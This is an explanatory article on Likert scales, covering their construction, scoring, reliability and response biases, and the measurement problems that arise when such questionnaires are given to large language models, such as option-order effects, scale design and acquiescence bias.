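# Likert Scales and the Problems of Surveying Large Language Models

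## What a Likert scale is and how it is built

A Likert scale is a questionnaire that measures an attitude or a personality trait by adding up graded answers to several statements. The American social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced it in 1932, and it has since spread from psychology to opinion polling, market research and public health. In the past few years, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and interpreted the totals as the model's values, opinions or personality. Likert designed the scale for people, and knowing how it works on them makes many of the problems with using it on models easier to understand.

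Here is one statement from the Internationalism scale in Likert's *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (1932). In the interest of permanent peace, it runs, "we should be willing to arbitrate absolutely all differences with other nations" that diplomacy cannot readily settle. The respondent picks one of five answers, each with a number behind it:

- Strongly approve: 5
- Approve: 4
- Undecided: 3
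- Disapprove: 2
- Strongly disapprove: 1

That is a Likert item, a single statement with a set of ordered answers. The words attached to the points are the anchors, and most later questionnaires use "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" instead. The Likert scale is the whole set of items, 24 of them for Internationalism, with the scores summed or averaged. *Capturing richer information*, an article on survey response formats, points out that the term properly covers only the combined responses to several items. Many people also use it for the five-point answer line itself. A study that asks a respondent only one agree-or-disagree question therefore uses a Likert item but not a Likert scale. This matters because someone may favour arbitration and still object to the word "absolutely" in a statement about it. Such a reaction fully affects a single answer, but reactions of this kind partly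 cancel in a sum over 24 statements.

### The judges Likert wanted to do without

The leading method before Likert came from Louis Thurstone at the University of Chicago. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), Thurstone starts with 100 to 150 written opinions on an issue such as pacifism, edits them down to 80 or 100, and prints each on a card. Two or three hundred judges then sort the cards into eleven piles, from most strongly affirmative to most strongly negative, with neutral opinions in the middle. They judge how pacifist each statement is, regardless of their own views. A statement's scale value is the median position the judges give it, and a statement they scatter over many piles is ambiguous. The finished scale has twenty or thirty statements, evenly spaced by scale value. Respondents tick every statement they agree with, and their score is the average (in later practice the median)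 scale value of the ticked statements.

The sorting gives the scale a unit of measurement, so any two statements one step apart should seem equally different. But it requires the labour of several hundred people before the survey can begin. Some also worried that the judges' own opinions would affect the scale values. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931) describes a test of this by his colleague Hinckley, who had three groups scale the same 114 statements about Black Americans: white students friendly to them, white students who thought them inferior, and educated Black judges. The three scales were practically identical, so the labour was the stronger objection.

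Likert asked whether the respondents' own answers could replace the judges. More than 2,000 students took his survey, and he analysed the answers of 650. His first scoring method, the "sigma" method, assumed that the attitude follows a bell curve in the group. Each answer is assigned a slice of the curve whose area equals the share of people who chose it. The answer's score is the average position within that slice, measured in standard deviations (sigmas) from the mean. If 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of the group choose the five answers in order, the sigma scores are −1.75, −0.86, 0, 0.86 and 1.75.

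Those steps are almost equal, so plain 1-to-5 numbers should do nearly as well. Likert found that they did, with totals from the two methods correlating at about .99. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two methods ranked and spaced everybody identically.) The match is worse on a lopsided item. With shares of 2, 5, 13, 40 and 40 per cent, the steps between neighbouring answers range from 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations. But over a couple of dozen items, that unevenness evidently makes little difference to who scores high and who scores low.

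Likert then compared the result with a war-attitude scale that D. D. Droba had built by Thurstone's method. The 24 Internationalism items were about as reliable, or consistent in measurement, as 44 items from Droba's scale. Likert also had students answer Droba's statements in the five-answer format, and scoring those answers from 1 to 5 gave a reliability of about .88, against .76 for Thurstone's scoring. *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales* (Likert, Roslow and Murphy, 1934) repeated the comparison with ten Thurstone scales and found the simpler scoring more reliable on all ten, in every group of students.

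Leonard Ferguson, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, was not persuaded that judges had become unnecessary. In *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction*, he pointed out that the war statements had already been through Thurstone's sorting, and that more answer steps were well known to raise reliability up to a limit. Both points are fair, and the ten-scale follow-up resolves neither, since it also used statements that judges had sorted. For his own test, Ferguson took a survey that other researchers had built by Likert's method and had a hundred people rate its statements as judges would. On most of its scales, the statements bunched at the two extremes with few in between, so Thurstone's scoring could not work. On the one scale with a better spread, the two methods' scores correlated .70.

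This seems to support a narrower conclusion than Ferguson's. Thurstone's method measures the degree of an attitude by which statements a person agrees with, so the scale needs mild, middling and extreme statements. Likert's method measures it by how strongly the person agrees or disagrees with each statement, which makes middling statements hard to score. Likert and colleagues had to discard some statements, mostly from the middle of Thurstone's range, because they could not tell which answer should count as 5. The simpler method does give up any outside check on what a statement means. The researcher decides which statements belong and in which direction to score each one, and only the pattern of answers can correct those decisions.

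### Writing, sifting and scoring the statements

Likert's procedure for building a scale begins with the wording of the statements. Each statement should express desired behaviour, such as what someone should do, rather than a fact, because people with opposite attitudes can accept the same fact. Thurstone's example was the claim that war is an incentive to inventive genius, which a pacifist might readily accept. It is harder to agree neutrally with a statement about what should happen.

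Each statement should also express only one idea. If a statement is double-barrelled, meaning it joins two ideas, the answer doesn't show which one the respondent had in mind. Likert and colleagues found an example in Droba's war scale: "Compulsory military training in all countries should be reduced but not eliminated." A firm opponent of military training disagrees because they want it eliminated, and a firm supporter disagrees because they want it kept as it is, so both give the same answer despite their opposite attitudes. Likert also wanted the typical answer to fall near the middle of the five options, since a statement that everybody approves doesn't show how respondents differ.

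About half the statements should then be worded in the opposite direction, so that agreement doesn't always indicate the same end of the attitude. Likert wanted to avoid "a stereotyped response", the habit of ticking down one side of the page. Items on which agreement shows more of the trait are called forward-keyed, and those on which it shows less are called reverse-keyed.

The last step is item analysis. The researcher gives the draft to a trial group and adds up each person's total score. The researcher can then correlate each item with the total. Likert and colleagues used a quicker method, comparing how roughly the top and bottom quarters of the group by total score answered each item. If the two quarters answer an item alike, it does not separate people as the other items do, and the researcher drops it. If the low scorers score clearly higher on an item, the researcher has probably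 keyed it backwards.

Scoring needs only one rule beyond addition. On a five-point reverse-keyed item, subtract the raw answer from 6, so that 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and 3 stays put. Here is a made-up four-item scale of internationalism, with one person's answers:

| Statement | Keying | Answer | Raw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries should take their disputes to an international court. | Forward | Agree | 4 | 4 |
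| Our country should put its own interests before any treaty. | Reverse | Disagree | 2 | 4 |
| Our country should give more power to international bodies. | Forward | Strongly agree | 5 | 5 |
| Our country should settle its quarrels without outside interference. | Reverse | Undecided | 3 | 3 |

The total is 16 on a range from 4 to 20, or an average of 4.0 per item, which is fairly internationalist. Without recoding, the total would have been 14.

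Someone who answers "agree" to everything without reading gives raw answers of 4, 4, 4, 4. The scores are 4, 2, 4, 2, and the total is 12, the exact midpoint. If all four statements had been forward-keyed, the same person would have scored 16 and looked just like the internationalist in the table. Balanced keying therefore prevents a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for an attitude, which matters even more with language models than with people. However, someone who is undecided on all four items also scores 12, and the two can be distinguished only by their separate answers.

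### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a questionnaire measures whatever it measures. In the retest method, researchers give the same people the same questions on two occasions and correlate the totals. The split-half method needs only one occasion, because researchers score the two halves of the questionnaire separately and correlate those scores. Since each half is shorter than the full scale, they use the Spearman-Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), to estimate the full scale's reliability from the correlation *r* between the halves. A correlation of .70 gives an estimated reliability of .82.

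The trouble with split halves is that there are many ways to split. Six items divide into equal halves in ten ways, and each gives a slightly different answer. Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach put forward in 1951, is in effect the average over all of them, as *We Can Do Better*, a primer on building attitude scales, explains it. For standardised items, *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the formula

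α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

where *k* is the number of items and *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs of items across respondents. With an average correlation of .30, four items give an alpha of .63 and 24 items give .91. The longer scale's items hang together no better than the shorter one's. There are simply more of them.

So a high alpha is weak evidence that a questionnaire measures one thing. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical questionnaires, repeats a calculation for three unrelated traits, with items that correlate .30 within each trait and zero across traits. Six items give an alpha of .28 and 18 items give .64, although the total still mixes three unrelated traits. The review also treats an alpha above .90 as suspect, since near-duplicate statements can easily produce one. A habit of agreeing with statements will also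 raise alpha if every item is forward-keyed.

Statisticians still argue about what alpha estimates. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, defend it as a lower bound on a score's reliability. Cronbach thought of it as the expected correlation between two tests drawn at random from the same pool of items, and later rejected the lower-bound reading, as *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* recounts. Under either reading, alpha doesn't test whether the items measure a single trait. Researchers test that with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together.

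Validity is how far a score reflects the trait it is named after and supports the conclusions people draw from it. A reliable score can still lack validity, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is perfectly consistent but gives the wrong weight. Evidence for validity has to come from outside the questionnaire: from other measures of the same trait, from groups known to differ on it, or from what people later do. Likert had a little such evidence. His Internationalism scale correlated .67 with Droba's war scale, which is respectable for two questionnaires on related subjects, though Ferguson noted that they may measure different things. Many questionnaires have less. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, a critique of how psychologists construct scales, cites a systematic review in which alpha was often the only evidence reported.

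Likert cautioned that his scales measured only verbal behaviour and depended on the honest cooperation of the people answering. Thurstone had already warned, at more length, that an attitude scale does not predict conduct and suits only situations with little pressure to give the approved answer. For example, a church school that surveys its own pupils about the church should not expect the truth. Thurstone added that if people do misrepresent themselves, the scale still measures the attitude "which they are trying to make people believe that they have".

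### Are the answers really numbers?

Adding up answers assumes that the step from "undecided" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Measurements with equal steps are interval data. Answers that have an order but no known distances between them are ordinal data. A single Likert item is at least ordinal, but researchers have argued for decades over whether it is safe to treat it as interval data.

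The defence of treating Likert answers as interval data is mostly practical. Mircioiu and Atkinson (2017), in *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale*, ran both kinds of statistical test on European pharmacists' four-point ratings of professional competencies. With more than 15 responses per group and distributions of similar shape, tests that assume interval data and tests that use only the order agreed in almost all cases. Huh and Gim (2025), in *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*, simulated a continuous attitude, cut it into two to seven answer points, and checked how often a standard *t*-test found a real but small difference between two groups of 300. The test found it 68 per cent of the time with the continuous values, 65 per cent with five-point answers and 50 per cent with two-point answers, and false alarms stayed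 near the usual 5 per cent in every version. Because the simulation cut the attitude into intervals of equal length, it shows that five-point answers lose little information, but it does not show what happens when the steps are unequal, which is the question in dispute.

On the other side, Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), found that every article they surveyed in three leading psychology journals treated ordinal answers as interval data. They showed that this practice can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. In an invented example of a reversal, one group's underlying attitude averages 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's averages 5.0 with a standard deviation of 3. Because the scale stops at 5, the second group's very high attitudes all count as 5, while its low ones still lower the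 average. The average answers come out at 4.3 and 3.9, so the group with the stronger attitude appears to have the weaker one. Averaging over several items does not fix this. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the cut-offs between answers along with each group's average and spread.

Averages will probably not mislead readers when the groups being compared have similar spreads and their answers are not clustered at one end of the scale. Readers can check this only if the researcher publishes the share of respondents who chose each answer as well as the mean.

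### Response biases in people

A response bias is a tendency to choose answers by their form or place on the scale, regardless of what the item says. The best known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Some people will agree with both a statement and its opposite, and this tendency is especially strong among children and the elderly. Balanced keying cancels acquiescence in the total score, as the four-item example showed, but it doesn't correct for a respondent who shifts every answer towards what sounds respectable.

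The midpoint is harder to interpret. Respondents who choose "undecided" may hold a settled middle position, have no opinion, or not want to think about the question, and some keep to the middle to avoid looking extreme. Relabelling the midpoint "neutral" changes little. Without a midpoint, respondents have to pick a side, so the survey records opinions for people who have none.

Order effects are changes in answers caused only by the order of the options. People lean towards options near the top of a printed list, but towards the last ones they heard when an interviewer reads the list aloud. To deal with this, survey researchers give half the sample the list in one order and half in the other. Language models show order effects too, but a researcher can give the same model both orders.

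## Asking the model: option order, letters and wording

Researchers give a language model a Likert item as a text prompt, which usually contains an instruction, the statement and a lettered or numbered list of answers. The model continues the text, and the researcher turns the continuation into a score. Details that a person filling in a form would hardly notice, such as whether the options have letters or numbers, can change a model's answer.

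### Reading probabilities or sampling answers

A model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time. Before writing each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can therefore get an answer by ending the prompt with "Answer:" and looking up the probabilities of the option letters. Suppose A has a probability of .30, B .15 and C .05, while tokens that aren't options share the other .50. Dividing each letter's probability by the three letters' total gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Researchers can also let the model write its answer, repeat the prompt many times and count how often it chooses each option.

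Probabilities give the full spread of answers from a single prompt, including an option the model would write once in a thousand attempts. But the calculation discards half the probability in this example, some of which might belong to the first word of a refusal. The most likely letter can also differ from the answer the model goes on to write. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) collect written text for that reason in *R.U.Psycho?*, which presents software for giving questionnaires to models. Researchers also may not have access to all the probabilities. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) could see only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's models. For most questions, none of the five was an option letter until they told the model to reply with a single letter. If a model reasons at length before answering,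 its first token isn't the answer.

Sampling shows what a user would see, including refusals, but it is less precise. An option with a true probability of 2 per cent will be missing from 50 sampled answers about 36 per cent of the time. The results also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, and researchers can't always change it. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, for example, ignores custom values, as Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) note in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*.

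Researchers also have to decide which option each written reply matches. Schelb and colleagues found that counting the words and numbers a reply shares with each option worked better than a model they had trained for the job. Unusable replies are a bigger problem. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on beliefs and values, to nine models. About 96 per cent of replies were valid options. But on questions about elections, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a "don't know" or an unusable reply 91 per cent of the time, so its average on those questions would be based on only the few remaining answers.

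Fifty answers from one model show the spread of that model's output, and collecting more only measures the same spread more precisely. They should not be counted as separate respondents either, and repeating one prompt cannot reveal an error that the prompt itself causes. Rupprecht and colleagues asked every version of every question 25 times. On ten-point questions, four of the nine models gave practically the same answer all 25 times. Reversing the list of options changed those four models' answers on 31 to 53 per cent of the full question set, so consistency under one prompt does not establish a firm opinion.

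### Four things a prompt can change

Take an item with the options "A. Agree; B. Undecided; C. Disagree". A researcher can change four features of that list and still be asking the same question:

| What changes | The new list |
|---|---|
| Position | C. Disagree; B. Undecided; A. Agree |
| Option letter | C. Agree; B. Undecided; A. Disagree |
| Anchor wording | A. Accurate; B. Neither accurate nor inaccurate; C. Inaccurate |
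| Number or sign of scale points | Five options instead of three, or +1, 0 and −1 instead of 3, 2 and 1 |

A list of options is usually reversed by writing "A. Disagree; B. Undecided; C. Agree". This moves "agree" from the top to the bottom and also changes its letter from A to C. If the answers then change, nobody can tell whether the position or the letter caused the change.

Published studies often differ in several of these features at once. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same 300-item personality questionnaire, using prompts from three earlier studies. One prompt had lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", another had numbered options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the third asked for a number from 1 to 5. The same model got very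 different personality scores from the three prompts, and in most comparisons the differences were statistically significant for every trait. The results don't show which feature caused the differences, but they do mean that readers shouldn't compare one study's score for a model with another's unless the prompts match.

### Letters and positions

The study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, first posted in 2023, is the best place to see how large these effects were in early models. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US census bureau's yearly demographic survey, to 43 models and read the letter probabilities. They then shuffled the answers, keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured how far each model favoured A:

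A-bias = *P*(A) − 1/*k*

Here *P*(A) is the probability of choosing A, averaged over the option orders, and *k* is the number of options. A model that ignores order has an A-bias of zero, because each answer appears under A equally often.

Suppose a question about a person's sex lists "A. Male; B. Female", and the model gives A a probability of .80. When the answers are swapped, so that A means female, the model gives A .70. The average for A is .75, so the A-bias is .75 − .50 = .25. The probability of "male" was .80 in the first order and .30 in the second, which averages to .55. A researcher who used only one order would have reported a population that was 80 per cent male from the first, or 70 per cent female from the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over every possible order for questions with up to six answers, and over a sample of orders for longer lists and for OpenAI's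 models.

All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. After averaging, the base models, which have learned only to continue text, split their answers almost evenly among the options whatever the question, so their apparent views had come from how the options were listed. For example, when asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, the base models split about evenly, though most Americans answer no.

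Models further trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their averaged answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, was nearer the census than an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. An even split is hardly a failure on questions about sex or health insurance, since a model has neither, but the same pattern appeared in opinion polls. This undermines findings that a model "represents" a particular social group, because a model whose answers are nearly even will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions.

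In that main experiment A always came first, so A-bias combined the effects of the letter and the top position. In a further test, the researchers shuffled letters and positions independently and found that the letter mattered more often than the position. When they replaced B with I, small models favoured I over A, perhaps because both are common first words in English sentences. With less conspicuous letters such as R, S and N, the effect of the letter weakened somewhat and the effect of position grew.

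Rupprecht and colleagues found that models preferred the last option in the list. They tested ten changes to the questions and answers in over 167,000 simulated interviews. When they reversed the order of the options, all nine models chose the original first option more often once it came last. The increase ranged from 5 per cent to 2,027 per cent, with Llama-3.1-8B showing the largest. A small starting count can easily inflate such percentages, but a preference shared by all nine models is unlikely to be due to chance.

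Several differences between the two studies probably explain why the direction changed:

- The census study read the probability of a letter, and much of what it found was attraction to the letter A. The World Values Survey study sampled written answers and used numbers, so there was no A to choose.
- Most of the census study's models were base models, while all nine in the later study had been through instruction training.
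- The later study's lists normally ended with "don't know", and reversal moved this option to the top. The share of "don't know" and unusable replies then fell from 40 to 8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19 to 2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. That fits a pull towards the end of the list, but it also means that some of the extra answers for the new last option came from "don't know" rather than from the opposite end of the scale.

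Nobody has varied these features one at a time across the same models, so we can only guess how much each contributes. It is also unclear how the later study numbered the options when it reversed the list. In its printed example each number stays with its anchor, but in its description of the method the options are renumbered. A researcher should therefore measure the direction of the effect for the model at hand rather than assume it from earlier work.

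An order effect can be large enough to change a diagnosis. Schelb and colleagues gave three models the Beck Depression Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 21 questions with answers scored from 0 to 3, and asked them to answer as people with various names. In the usual order, Qwen scored as normal, GPT-4o mini as having a mild mood disturbance and Llama as moderately depressed. The researchers then reversed and renumbered the answers and converted the results back to the original scoring. GPT-4o mini and Llama scored significantly lower, enough to change their severity levels, while Qwen scored slightly higher. A tendency to choose answers near the end of the list, or answers with higher numbers, would produce the drop in GPT-4o mini and Llama. Because a higher score means more depression on every question, even a small tendency adds up across all 21.

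### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means asking the same item with the options in different orders, or under different letters, and averaging the recoded answers. Recoding scores each answer by its anchor, regardless of its letter.

Suppose the usual list runs from "strongly agree" (5) down to "strongly disagree" (1), and a model averages 4.2 on an item. With the list reversed, it averages 3.4 after recoding. If order pushes the answers equally far in opposite directions, then:

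- Usual order: estimate + order effect = 4.2
- Reverse order: estimate − order effect = 3.4

The estimate is the average, 3.8, and the order effect is half the gap, 0.4. Some researchers might report the whole gap of 0.8, so reports should state which figure they use. Forgetting to recode the reversed list is a worse mistake, because its average would then appear to be 2.6 and the "corrected" score would be 3.4.

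The correction has limits. A model that averages 4.9 in one order has almost no room to be pushed higher, so order may not shift its scores equally in both directions. Reversal also leaves "undecided" third, under the letter C, so it can't correct for a pull towards the middle of the list. Rotating the options through all five places would correct for that, but it would also break up the natural sequence from agreement to disagreement, which might itself affect the answers.

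A bigger problem is that counterbalancing can make a meaningless answer look moderate. A model that always picks the first option scores 5 in one order and 1 in the other, for an estimate of 3.0. A model that chooses "undecided" both times gets the same estimate. Only the order effect distinguishes them, at 2.0 for the first model and zero for the second, so researchers should publish it beside the estimate. The even answers in the census study are ambiguous for the same reason, since a model that always chose A would also have perfectly even answers after averaging.

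Researchers should calculate order effects item by item, because total scores can hide them. If a model favours the first option and "agree" is listed first, its score rises on forward-keyed items and falls on reverse-keyed ones. On a scale with equal numbers of each, the total may barely change when the options are reversed, even though every answer has shifted. Counterbalancing the option order does not correct a tendency to choose "agree" wherever it appears, which has to be addressed in scoring.

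Sometimes reversing the list changes little. In the World Values Survey study, Gemini-1.5-Pro gave exactly the same spread of answers in both orders on 69 per cent of questions and Mistral-7B on 68 per cent, although Llama-3.2-1B never did. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini read short arguments and picked the writer's position from five options, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". It identified the intended position 57.0 per cent of the time in the usual order, 58.4 per cent in reverse and 56.9 per cent when averaged over shuffled lists. However, the model was judging a text rather than describing itself, and its overall success rate could stay steady even if reordering moved its errors from one position to another.

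All these order tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are a poor guide to current models. Asking in both orders only doubles the number of prompts, and some researchers now do it routinely. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had eleven models rate invented job applicants, tenants and others. The researchers kept the numbers in place, reversed the anchors and took 200 answers per prompt.

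### Wording and typing errors

Models can also be sensitive to the wording of a question, which counterbalancing doesn't change. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions based on US opinion polls, sampling 50 answers to each question. Some pairs differed in a way known to sway people, such as adding "Wouldn't you agree". Others differed only in typing errors that people read past, such as "yeans" for "years" or "sicence" for "science".

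The typing errors produced statistically significant shifts in all nine models. They moved the chat versions of Llama 2, which had received extra training on human preferences, more than the base versions. Where both versions shifted significantly, the chat model moved further in 23 of 29 comparisons, and its shifts were 81 per cent larger on average. Yet the chat models were generally less affected by the changes that sway people, so a model that resists leading questions may still give unstable answers. People are easier to sway when they are unsure, but the models were less likely to shift significantly on questions where their original answers were more uncertain.

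The typing errors also serve as a control. If reversing the options shifts an item's score by 0.3 and a typo shifts it by the same amount, the answer is generally unstable, and the researcher has little reason to attribute the shift to option order.

Combining changes can also affect answers more than either change alone. In the study by Rupprecht and colleagues, Gemini-1.5-Pro kept the same spread of answers on 69 per cent of questions after a reversal of the option order and on 55 per cent after a paraphrase, but on only 24 per cent after both. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a model look steadier than it is. A sensible minimum is to write two or three paraphrases of each item and ask each in both orders.

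### The number and sign of the scale points

The remaining choice is the scale itself, which Jo and colleagues tested in October 2026 with five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity, rather than describing themselves. The 16 scale designs combined whole-number or decimal answers, ranges of 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and signed or unsigned numbers (for example, −2 to +2 or 1 to 5).

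To compare the designs, the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1:

*z* = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The researchers converted scores to a range from 0 to 1, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a +1 on a scale from −2 to +2 both became .75. They then compared scales that differed in only one feature. On average, changing one feature moved a text's score by about .10. When the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high thirds, such a change also moved about 20 per cent of texts into a different third.

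Some of that movement is unavoidable. A score of .75 has no equivalent on a three-point scale, so a model answering in whole numbers must choose .5 or 1. This rounding helps explain why changing the number of points moved whole-number scores by .128 but decimal scores by only .068. Changing the sign also moved scores, by .085, but rounding cannot explain that effect because a scale from −2 to +2 has as many steps as one from 1 to 5.

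The effect depended heavily on what the models were rating. A single change altered the category of 8 to 10 per cent of texts for sentiment and 13 to 15 per cent for political leaning, but 29 to 40 per cent for toxicity. Sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites, while toxicity runs from none to a lot. On signed scales, the models seem to have treated zero as "not toxic", although the instructions put "not toxic" at the negative end. With decimal answers, they rated about half the comments as highly toxic on signed scales and between 12 and 22 per cent on unsigned ones. People similarly tend to read a negative number as the opposite of a quality rather than its absence.

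If this carries over to questionnaires, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" should be among the safer scales, because it has two opposite ends. Negative numbers would be riskier on a scale from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". Adding a midpoint also affects answers. When Rupprecht and colleagues compared four-point and five-point versions of the same questions, every model's average answer was 0.16 to 0.53 points closer to the centre with the midpoint.

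Jo and colleagues found that detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference, and that the highest reasoning settings reduced the average shift by no more than .016. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the main analysis on at least one other scale. For an established questionnaire, the original scale should remain the main version, since the human results available for comparison were collected on it.

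## Scoring the questionnaire: separating trait from response bias

Counterbalancing does not remove a tendency to choose "agree", which can easily pass for a trait. Suppose a ten-item extraversion scale has only forward-keyed items, and a model answers 4 to all of them. Its average of 4.0 looks like a clear, steady trait. If several models take the scale and each repeats its own number, one always 4 and another always 2, the items correlate perfectly and Cronbach's alpha reaches 1, its highest possible value, even though none of the models has responded to the meaning of any statement.

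With half the items reverse-keyed, all these models would score exactly 3.0, the same as a genuinely moderate model. To tell them apart, the researcher has to compare the answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before combining them.

### Two estimates from one set of answers

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, build that comparison into a measurement model. They treat each raw answer as a sum:

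answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's position on the scale. Bias is a constant shift up or down the answer scale, regardless of the item's content. Noise is everything else that varies from item to item.

On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3. Over many items the noise roughly cancels, which leaves two averages:

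- Forward mean = trait + bias
- Raw reverse mean = 6 − trait + bias

"Raw" means before recoding. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Rearranging gives the two estimates:

- Trait = 3 + (forward mean − raw reverse mean) / 2
- Bias = (forward mean + raw reverse mean) / 2 − 3

If a model has a forward mean of 4.2 and a raw reverse mean of 3.4, its trait score is 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4 and its bias is 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2, a strong trait, while one who used only the reverse items would recode 3.4 to 2.6 and report a trait below the midpoint. The gap between these two scores is always twice the bias.

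Most questionnaires fall between these extremes. If a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average score after recoding is trait + (1 − 2*p*) × bias. With 30 per cent reverse-keyed items, the same model scores 3.72. The bias drops out of the score only at 50 per cent. Even then, the researcher should report it, because a trait score of 3.4 is less trustworthy with a bias of 0.8 than with none.

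The method assumes that forward and reverse items are true opposites. Someone could honestly agree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", an example pair from Meyer and colleagues, and the formula would count some of that agreement as bias. Giving the same items to people helps test the assumption. If people who agree more with the forward items agree less with the reverse ones, the wording probably doesn't explain the models' contradictions.

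### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues made that comparison with the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item inventory that measures the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The researchers gave the inventory to 56 instruction-trained models, 46 of them open-weight (free to download) and 10 proprietary, and presented each item in a fresh conversation. The human answers came from an existing sample of 20,993 people.

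For each trait, the forward means were correlated with the raw reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together, so the correlation is positive. In the statistical model, the covariance of the two means equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.

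| Trait | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

People who agree that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool, but models that agree with the first kind of statement tend to agree with the second too.

The correlation converts directly into a bias share, the part of the systematic difference between respondents that comes from bias:

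bias share = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, this gives a share of 84 per cent in models and 9 per cent in people. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 81 to 90 per cent in models and from 9 to 16 per cent in people.

Excluding the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items only lowered the correlations to between +.55 and +.74. Because models also handle negation poorly, Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without reverse items that contain a negation such as "not", which changed the correlations by .08 at most.

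The bias share describes differences between models, so it doesn't mean that bias produced 84 per cent of any one answer. The share would also be high if developers had trained every model to have the same personality, because the models' traits would then vary little. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, since the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. But the size of the bias in scale points is generally easier to interpret than its share.

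More capable models showed less response bias. Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

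Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human respondent, which makes every model look worse. Across the questionnaires with enough items of both kinds, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers. However, averaging thousands of people also cancels real biases in opposite directions, so the median person seems the fairer standard. By that standard, the best models of spring 2026 had a moderate problem with personality items, and the open-weight models had a serious one.

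### How bias inflates Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha depends on how strongly the items correlate, and response bias affects those correlations differently depending on the keying. It makes scores on two forward-keyed items rise and fall together, as a trait would, but it pushes scores on a forward-keyed item and a recoded reverse-keyed item in opposite directions.

Suppose trait and bias together produce half the variation in each answer, and noise produces the rest. If bias accounts for .84 of that first half, as it does for the models on neuroticism, two items keyed the same way correlate .50, while a forward item and a recoded reverse item correlate −.34. Ten forward-keyed items then have an alpha of .91, but five forward and five reverse items have an average correlation of only .03 and an alpha of .26. With the human bias share of .09, switching from ten forward items to the mixed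 set lowers alpha only from .91 to .89. An alpha of .91 from an all-forward scale therefore doesn't indicate whether the respondents resemble the people or the models.

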